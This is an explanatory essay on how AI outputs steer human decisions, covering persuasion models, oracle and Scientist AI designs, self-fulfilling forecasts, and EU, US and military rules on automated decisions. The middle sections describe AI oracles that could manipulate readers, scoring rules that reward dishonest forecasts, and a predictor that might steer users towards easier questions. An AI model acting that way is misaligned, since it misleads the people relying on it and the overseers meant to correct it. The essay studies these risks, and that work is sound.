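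Selective disclosure can help the receiver too. For example, a buyer who can take in only one fact about a car may prefer to hear the one that matters to them. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigns that use personal data to choose what to reveal to each consumer or voter. Whether both sides benefit depends on how much the senders compete and whether people are wary of the data collection.

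Receivers can also defend themselves with their own evidence. When the judge convicts in the original example, the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, so the slightest further evidence of innocence would change the verdict. Suppose the judge can also run an alibi check, independent of the prosecutor's investigation, that clears half of all innocent defendants and no guilty ones. The check saves 15 of the 30 innocent people the judge would have convicted, so convictions fall from 60 to 45 and the judge is right 85% of the time.

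But a prosecutor who knows about the alibi check can plan for it by choosing a cruder investigation that incriminates 60 of the 70 innocent people. The check clears 30 of them, and the judge convicts the other 30 along with the 30 who are guilty, so the judge is again right 70% of the time. A check that cleared 80% of the innocent would help more, because it would leave only 14 innocent people whom the judge could convict. An independent check is therefore most useful when it is strong or when the sender can't anticipate it.

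### When it is rational to approve without checking

Checking takes time, and a rational person may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows when. As before, the superior learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. Let *B* be the value to the superior of the best project, and α the share of that value the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite. The superior's expected payoff is:

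*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − the cost of investigating

The first term covers a superior who knows the facts, and the second covers one who rubber-stamps. With the earlier figures of *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, and with *B* = 100 and α = 0.6, the payoff before costs is 20 + 43.2, or 63.2. A superior who refused every proposal they hadn't investigated would get only 20. Approving proposals without investigating them is therefore sensible here, even though the subordinate often proposes something that isn't best for the superior.

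The formula also shows how much an investigation is worth. Raising *E* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (1 − α*e*) × *B*, which is 0.46 in this example. If the subordinate improves until α and *e* are both 0.95, the gain drops to about 0.10. As information systems become more accurate and better suited to their users' aims, rational users will therefore check them less, and real authority will move to the systems even if users have no automation bias.

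Approving without checking makes sense only if the subordinate's favourite is at least as good for the superior as doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if some plausible projects would do harm, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules those out. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may not want to share information that would make the superior's own investigation easier. The subordinate gains from sharing it only if β, the share of their best possible benefit that they can expect when the superior chooses, is greater than *e*, the probability that the subordinate learns the facts. A subordinate who learns the facts nine times in ten will therefore withhold the information unless the superior's choice would give them more than 90% of what their own would. A subordinate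 whom the superior could not overrule would gain from a better-informed superior. When interests conflict, reserving the final decision for the superior can thus reduce what the superior learns.

This result applies more naturally to the company that supplies the software than to the software itself, which has no career to protect. For example, a travel site that earns commission on some hotels has a reason to make it hard for customers to compare hotels independently, even if customers make every booking themselves.

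### Counting the same evidence twice

Rational receivers know how their sources are related, but real people often treat two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, an error called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects people who use AI. In its main model, the AI's output, which the paper calls a recommendation, is an estimate of an unknown quantity that the person combines with their own estimate.

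One example concerns a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both do so independently, it is 83.1%. But if the AI examined the same scan as the doctor and reached its conclusion in the same way, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will then be 83% sure of a diagnosis that is probably wrong, though neither the doctor nor the AI has misreported anything.

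In the main model, the person and the AI each average a set of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let *s* be the precision of what everyone believes at the start, *h* that of the person's clues, *a* that of the AI's clues, and *T* the sum of all three. A person working alone has an expected squared error of 1 / (*s* + *h*). A person who uses the AI and neglects the overlap has an expected squared error of:

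1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The first term is what the error would be if the clues were independent, and the second is the extra error caused by their overlap. If less than half of the AI's information is already familiar, the AI always helps. If more than half is, the AI makes decisions worse unless its precision exceeds (2λ − 1) × (*s* + *h*).

Suppose *s* and *h* are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and the overlap is 80%. A person who neglects the overlap has an expected error of 0.5 without the AI and 0.528 with it. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would do slightly better with the AI, at 0.493. If the overlap is 20%, even the person who neglects it does better with the AI, at 0.432. In this model, then, accurate information does harm only when the person makes a mistake, whereas the prosecutor can influence a judge who makes none.

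Amin and colleagues also find that if AI keeps improving and people keep making this mistake, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than a person using it. A person who combined the evidence correctly would always have something to add. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves measuring overlap in real work to future research. Overlap is probably high when a radiologist and an AI read the same image, and lower when a doctor has also examined the patient.

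Amin and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin that a persuader can fully exploit correlation neglect to manipulate beliefs, so the limit of *p*/*t* no longer holds. Suppose a weak witness statement multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.4. It should raise the judge's estimate from 30% to 37.5%, which is too low to convict. But if the judge reads the same statement in a police report, a news article and an AI summary, and counts it as three separate pieces of evidence, the estimate rises to 54% and the judge convicts.

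## AI confined to answering questions and making forecasts

The prosecutor who designed an investigation to win convictions and the manufacturer who hid unfavourable drug reports both had goals. Some AI researchers want to build very capable systems that have no such goals, or that could not advance them by influencing readers. These systems would answer questions and make forecasts, and people would decide what to do.

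### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also discusses the design. An oracle may still have a goal, such as earning a high score for its answers, so its designers have to ensure that it gains nothing by manipulating the people who read those answers and are supposed to make all the decisions.

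Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested an alternative called tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The model for a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the driver to use or ignore. According to *Tools versus agents*, Karnofsky's tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, then describes that action, its likely effects and some good alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action. The result is not supposed to be the tool's own goal, and the user decides whether to pursue it.

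Under the four-stage scheme, however, a tool AI goes beyond the information stages because it recommends an action. Critics also replied that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. A driver can check a route against a map, but perhaps nobody can check a plan to cure cancer with a newly designed protein. The program then has to choose what to explain. If it picks the explanation that will most improve the user's understanding, or most please the user, it is choosing words for their effect on the user.

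The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summed up the idea as building honesty into AI to make it safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account.

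The core of the system is a predictor, which outputs the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training pushes its answers towards the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data. No step of training may reward or select a version of the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested", meaning it has no stake in what happens. Some parts of the design, including the software that would label the data, so far exist only as requirements.

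In the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI helps human researchers and checks the actions of other AI systems. In the 2026 design, separate code called a scaffold withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, says in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the system could also block harmful actions by other AIs.

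A system that automatically blocks actions does more than gather and analyse information, even if its predictor does only that. People make their decision earlier, when they write the scaffold and set its threshold for blocking. Setting that threshold requires the same kind of value judgement as setting one for investigating families.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it predicts, even if the forecaster is honest and has no goals. This problem does not arise when a machine describes ice on a wing.

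Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 50%, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or more, many of them panic and the chance is 90%. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because publishing it would make the chance 5%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate.

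Both forecasts are honest and rest on the same facts about the bank, but announcing one instead of the other raises the chance of a run by 85 percentage points, so choosing between them is steering in the strict sense. Better analysis of the bank's accounts would not remove this influence, because the forecaster already knows exactly what each announcement would do. More rational customers would not remove it either, because anyone who expects the others to withdraw their money is right to withdraw too.

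Economists proved in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists even though people react to it, provided that their reactions change smoothly as the forecast changes (recounted in Heitzig, 2026, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*). Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always find such forecasts efficiently, but adds that they are not always desirable.

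*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Let θ stand for the settings of a model, D(θ) for the data that the world produces when people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ for the model's error on one case, *Z*. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if:

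θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ*)

In words, no other model would predict better in the world that this one has brought about, so retraining on new data would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal model is different. It has the lowest error when each model is judged in the world that it would itself create:

argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

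A model can therefore become optimal partly by making the world easier to predict.

In the bank example, forecasts of 5% and 90% are both stable. A forecaster who first announced a 30% chance of a run for many similar banks would see runs at 5% of them and settle on 5%. One who started at 60% would see runs at 90% and settle on 90%. Both would have learned correctly from experience, but their starting guesses would have determined how many banks had runs. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point when, among other conditions, a small change in the model has only a small effect on the world. The bank example breaks this condition, because raising the forecast from 49% to 50% raises the chance of a run from 5% to 90%.

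### What happens when accuracy earns the reward

An obvious way to choose between the two forecasts is to train the AI to be as accurate as possible. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If the forecast is *p* and the resulting chance of a run is *q*, the expected squared error is:

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)²

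The second part is zero for any honest forecast. The first part is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast, so the AI would score better by announcing 5%. Nearly everyone would prefer that result, but it is luck. The 5% forecast scores better only because it is closer to certainty than the 90% forecast. If the two accurate forecasts were 10% and 95%, the errors would be 0.09 and 0.0475, and the same training would favour the bank run.

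When the chance of a run changes gradually with the forecast, accuracy can even reward dishonesty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which the resulting chance is:

*q* = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The table applies the error formula to their example.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
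|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Only the first three forecasts are honest, but announcing that a run is certain gets the best score. That announcement overstates the danger, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the score.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this case is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, and excluding forecasts of complete certainty, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. For questions with two possible answers, they found scoring rules that keep the dishonesty as small as desired. But these rules make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which would be impractical, and they still favour either the highest or the lowest honest forecast. No such rule exists for questions with three or more possible answers.

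People might refuse to act on forecasts that lead to disaster, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that this would encourage an AI to look for predictable futures that merely seem good to the people reading about them. People may also bring about a future that looks bad if acting on the forecast makes sense for each of them, as when customers withdraw their money in a bank run. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay sceptical of these designs, adds that a question-answering AI might manipulate users into asking easier questions.

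All these problems come from rewarding the AI for accuracy in a world that its own forecasts have changed. Training can instead treat the outcome as fixed whenever it adjusts the forecast, as ordinary retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts without rewarding the AI for choosing one such forecast over another. The forecast it settles on then depends on incidental details such as where training started. Such an AI is safer than one that looks for the most predictable future, but it could still settle on a forecast that causes a bank run.

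### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the reward for influence even if the AI cares about nothing except its score. They call the design a counterfactual oracle. The AI gives its answer and then shuts down before anyone reads it. Usually people then read the answer and the AI's score is zero. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the AI automatically. The reward is:

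*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates. The AI can earn a score only when nobody sees its answer, so it cannot gain by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to report what it expects would happen if nobody read the answer.

The main drawback of training an AI to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast is that people do see it, and their response can make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to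 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden predictions. The only accurate public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Such an error can be serious, as the bank example shows. If rumours mean that the chance of a run would be 60% without any forecast, a counterfactual oracle reports 60%. The newspaper prints it, customers panic, and the chance rises to 90%. The AI has made a run more likely, even though it had nothing to gain from one. If the chance without a forecast had been 20%, its answer would have calmed customers and lowered the chance to 5%.

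The design also limits what people can ask. The automatic system must be able to check the answer without human help, and the event being predicted has to happen. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. People must also do without the hidden answers. They cannot ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the AI's own planning model, so people can read all of them.

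Heitzig objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual answer knows its premise is false. This is a good objection when the reader wants to know what will happen, but it is less persuasive for warnings. An engineer who learns that a dam has a 60% chance of failing if nobody acts has the information needed to decide whether to act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that forecasts of danger ought to prompt action that makes them false, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes a similar point about predicting an illness in order to prevent it. Counterfactual answers do harm mainly when readers mistake them for forecasts of what will actually happen.

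### Choosing among accurate forecasts

In Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer questions about the effects of its own published forecasts, such as "How likely is a run if the newspaper announces 5%?" The scaffold then looks for a forecast that would still be accurate after publication. If there are several, it chooses between them using written criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm.

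For the bank, this rule would select 5%, and few people would object. Other cases would be more controversial. If a forecast that a small party will do well wins it votes, forecasts of 5% and 20% of the vote might both be accurate, and a rule that picks one of them favours some parties over others. Writing the rule down lets people see and challenge this choice, but the people who write the software are still making a political choice.

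Heitzig proposes that the AI report a set of probabilities rather than choose one. The set must remain correct whichever part of it readers believe. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if announced.

Suppose the start-up would have a 40% chance with no forecast, and people react to a range no more extremely than they would to the single figures within it. Heitzig's basic rule, restricted to ranges, then gives "10% to 40%". The 40% is the chance without a forecast, and the 10% is the accurate forecast someone would reach by starting at 40% and repeatedly correcting for readers' reactions. This range leaves out 80% and 90%. A more even-handed version of the rule includes every accurate forecast and gives "10% to 90%".

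This takes the choice away from the AI, as Heitzig intended, but the forecast still influences the outcome. In a more detailed version of the example, where uncertainty unsettles the founder, announcing "10% to 90%" leads to a success rate of about 41%, whereas announcing "90%" would have led to 90%. Heitzig acknowledges that choosing between the narrow and the even-handed rule is a real modelling decision. Someone has to make it, and it may affect whether the company survives.

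Another option is to show a person how each possible forecast would affect the outcome before publishing any of them. A bank regulator could learn privately that announcing a 5% chance of a run would lead to a 5% chance, and that announcing 90% would lead to a 90% chance, and then decide what to announce knowing the effect. This would not work for a chatbot that answers every customer directly, because nobody would see its forecasts before they reached the people whose reactions determine the outcome.

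### Whether steering needs a goal

Supporters of these designs argue that a system without goals has nothing to steer towards. Bengio and colleagues make this argument precise for harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. To bring about such a harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in many answers that fitted together. Errors rarely fit together by chance, and training that ignores consequences has no direct reason to favour the few predictors whose errors do. They prove, under stated conditions, that:

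P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. As an illustration, if *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that *C* and *R* are small, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions.

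This reasoning is a strong reply to the fear of a scheming oracle, as long as training ignores consequences. But it does not cover the bank example, because a forecast of 90% is not an error and needs no coordination with other answers. The proof also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and the possibility that somebody chose the training data to steer people.

The opposing argument is that selecting among true answers shapes outcomes even if the selector has no goal. Ballot order and Kentucky's risk labels both changed people's decisions, though neither had a goal. A forecasting system that makes each forecast as if nobody will read it could still push thousands of banks in the same direction without aiming to. Its influence could be larger than a human manipulator's because so many people would rely on it.

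These arguments are compatible because they concern different dangers. The lack of a goal matters most when someone tries to correct the system. The prosecutor could plan around the judge's alibi check, but a forecaster with no interest in the verdict would not, so people could measure and adjust for its influence without it working against them.

However, they would first have to notice the influence, which is hard because self-fulfilling forecasts prove accurate. If the newspaper announced a 90% chance of a run at each of 100 banks, about 90 of them would suffer one, as forecast. No one could tell from that record that announcing a 5% chance instead would have prevented about 85 of the runs.

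## How law and procedure separate informing from deciding

When a bank refuses a loan because another company's software gave the applicant a low score, it isn't obvious which company made the decision. The answer affects who has to explain the refusal and whether the applicant can challenge it. Laws that restrict automated decisions therefore need a test for when a system that only supplies information has in effect made the decision.

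The tests for separating informing from deciding differ considerably. The test in European data protection law depends on how heavily people rely on the system's output, while the one in the European Union's AI Act is based mostly on the task the system performs. Under American rules on medical software, it matters whether a doctor can check the basis of the software's advice. Definitions of autonomous weapons usually depend on whether a person approves the attack.

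### The credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as automatically refusing an online credit application. These decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

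SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

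In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the score played a "determining role" in whether banks granted loans. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The calculation was automated, and the court considered its effect significant because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's application when the score was too low.

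The score therefore still falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The court found the automation at the agency, where software produced the score, and considered the bank's role only to judge how much the score mattered to the decision.

The court was also trying to close a gap in protection. If calculating a score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so would not have to explain the logic behind the score. OQ might have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so it couldn't explain it.

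Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling treats the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision when one lender uses it but only information when another does. The court did not say what share of refusals would be enough to make a score a decision.

A lender can also rely heavily on a score without being steered by it. Suppose one bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, but would have refused nearly all of them anyway after reading their bank statements, so the score changes few outcomes. A second bank often overrides the score, but one in ten applicants just below a category boundary is refused a loan they would have got just above it, much as Kentucky's risk labels affected bail. The first bank resembles SCHUFA's clients much more closely, so the court's test is more likely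 to catch the score that changes fewer outcomes.

This is a weakness in the test as a way of detecting influence. But a court would struggle to do much better without an experiment, and the ruling at least gives people in OQ's position someone to ask.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the court's February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, which requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim before an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information.

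### When a human review counts

A company can avoid Article 22 if a person really makes the decision. Europe's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token review. Article 22 still applies if someone approves every score without considering it.

A case against Uber suggests what meaningful review requires. Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) recounts that, for three of them, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

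These are sensible things to check, and a company can document them, but they are less useful against steering. A reviewer may have full authority to reinstate a driver but still depend on a file that the fraud software compiled. If the file lists ten suspicious journeys and omits the road closure that explains them, the reviewer sees no reason to reinstate the driver.

In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about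 these automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine.

Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. At present, a company that claims an automated decision was necessary for a contract may have to explain why a human couldn't have made it equally well. Turki reports that under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made the decision would no longer be enough on its own to show that automation was unnecessary. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute think this would have strengthened Uber's position in the fraud case. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

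Governments seem less keen on the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position. Parliament was still discussing it in mid-November. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

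Rijo reports that British law, by contrast, has permitted significant automated decisions since February 2026, as long as the company provides safeguards and the decision does not use especially sensitive data, such as health records. British companies therefore have less to gain from claiming that a person decided.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who can receive public benefits. Developers of high-risk systems have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

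- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

An exception keeps the last condition from exempting nearly all information-stage automation, as it otherwise might, since analysis is preparation for a decision. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* explains that a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability or performance at work. Credit scoring does this, as does software that ranks job applicants by how suitable they seem.

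The European Commission published draft guidance on these rules, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on 19 May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly in the draft because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Another firm, Freshfields, says narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured information into structured data and sorting documents into predefined categories.

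The draft also rules out an exemption for any system that belongs to a larger AI system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains. Otherwise, a recruitment company might divide its product into one program that extracts skills from applications, another that summarises them and a third that compares the summaries, then call each one preparatory. Freshfields adds that a component can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

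The AI Act's test therefore covers effects as well as tasks, because it includes the words "materially influence". But the developer applies the test based on what the system is intended to do, whereas the Court of Justice considered how banks were already using a score. These examples suggest that the two approaches can lead to different answers about the same software.

| System | Is its output a decision under the SCHUFA ruling? | Is it high-risk under the AI Act? |
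|---|---|---|
| Credit score that lenders nearly always follow | Yes | Yes, because it profiles people |
| The same score at a lender that gives it little weight | Probably not | Yes, for the same reason |
| Software that sorts job applications by document type | No | Probably not, because the task is narrow and procedural |
| Software that finds relevant passages in a benefit claimant's file | Depends on how officials use it | Possibly not, if the task is only preparatory |

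A developer can apply a test based on the task before selling the system, so customers don't have to wait for years of refused loans to find out which rules apply. The test also covers scores that people treat with caution now but may come to rely on later. However, it can miss tasks that look harmless but have a large effect.

The last row of the table is the hardest case. The AI Act's preamble gives searching and indexing files as examples of preparatory work. Suppose an official asks the software for signs of undeclared income, and it finds five unexplained bank deposits but not the letter showing that they were a loan from the claimant's sister. The software has not evaluated anyone or recommended anything, but the official will probably stop the benefit. To learn how often such omissions matter, a developer would have to compare officials' decisions with and without the missing documents,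 and none of the four conditions requires this.

Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply the exemption. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on separate amendments to the AI Act on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes extensions of up to two years to key compliance deadlines. The guidance is also late. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Secure Privacy adds that the guidance is not law but will be the starting point for the authorities that enforce the Act.

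### Medical software that a doctor can check

American law separates informing from deciding differently. A 2016 statute exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces. It must work with medical information of the kind found in patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional or give them recommendations. And it must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

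A program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is a medical device, even though it doesn't say what to do. But one that recommends an antibiotic may be exempt from device rules if it shows the doctor the guideline and test results behind its advice. This is nearly the reverse of the usual assumption that a machine takes over authority when it starts to recommend.

The hotline and icing experiments somewhat support this approach, because wrong descriptions seemed to influence people less when people could check the descriptions. Whether people can check an output may matter more than whether it is phrased as advice.

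The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, initially interpreted the exemption strictly. Its 2022 guidance excluded software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options, and software that gave a risk score for a particular disease. The FDA relaxed the guidance in January 2026, and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

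The change seems reasonable. Adding two poor treatments to a good one would satisfy a rule that requires a list, but it would not give the doctor more real choice. In the sepsis experiment, clinicians made better decisions with a single recommended treatment than with a list of options.

Protecting patients therefore depends more on the requirement that doctors be able to review the basis for the software's output. It requires only that the software make review possible. A doctor with 30 patients to see may never open the explanation, and has less reason to do so as the software becomes more accurate. The explanation also includes only selected facts, so a conscientious doctor can review everything on the screen and still be misled. Review protects patients best when the doctor can also consult the full record and has time to read it.

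### Targets that a machine proposes

Armed forces use AI to search satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence for possible targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats these decision support systems separately from autonomous weapons because the two raise different problems. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a commercial example, combines data from sources such as satellites, radar and social media, detects vehicles and structures, and can alert users when conditions they have set are met. The company says users can also query it in plain English.

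Some of these functions belong to the information stages, but support systems can also nominate people or objects as targets, or rank possible courses of action. Nominating a target is hard to classify because a statement like "This man is a militant commander" describes a person, but also works as a recommendation when it appears on a list for selecting people to attack.

A person's approval usually keeps such systems outside the rules on autonomous weapons. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Weapons that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them count as semi-autonomous if the operator decides which ones to engage. Software that only produces a list may not count as a weapon at all. The AI Act also excludes systems used solely for military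 purposes.

The best-known account of how people review such lists is Yuval Abraham's +972 Magazine article *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people as suspected militants. The officers said that early in Israel's war in Gaza, the army approved the use of the system's lists after a check of several hundred names found them about 90% accurate. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

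At that speed, one officer can get through 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. If 10% of the names are wrong, the system has misidentified 100 people, and confirming that each person is a man would catch very few of those mistakes. The officer is formally allowed to reject any name, but in practice has almost no control over who is on the list.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. Outsiders can't establish how common 20-second reviews were, because the interviews were anonymous and the records are closed to them. But even if the system is only a database, it can have a determining role if analysts accept nearly everything it produces, as SCHUFA's score did in banks' lending decisions.

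Militaries also have serious arguments for these systems. Modern sensors collect far more data than human analysts can read, and Wood and colleagues consider automated processing increasingly unavoidable. People working without them make mistakes too. One of Abraham's sources said they trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A system that finds a school beside a weapons store could prevent an attack that a tired analyst would have approved.

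According to Wood and colleagues, critics fear that decision-support systems will worsen automation bias, encourage people to act when they should wait, and lead to more civilian harm. They also worry about framing. A commander who sees a target's military value in large type and the estimated civilian deaths on another page may approve more strikes than one who sees both together. The systems' overall effect on civilian deaths would depend on how accurate they are, how many more strikes they make possible, and how people use them. Armies rarely publish the data needed to measure this effect.

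New international rules on autonomous weapons may not change much for AI that only proposes targets. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft the rules, without deciding whether they would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The experts' earlier working text describes autonomous weapons as able to identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. If the final rules keep this definition, they will not cover a system that proposes targets as long as a person approves each strike, even if the approval takes 20 seconds.

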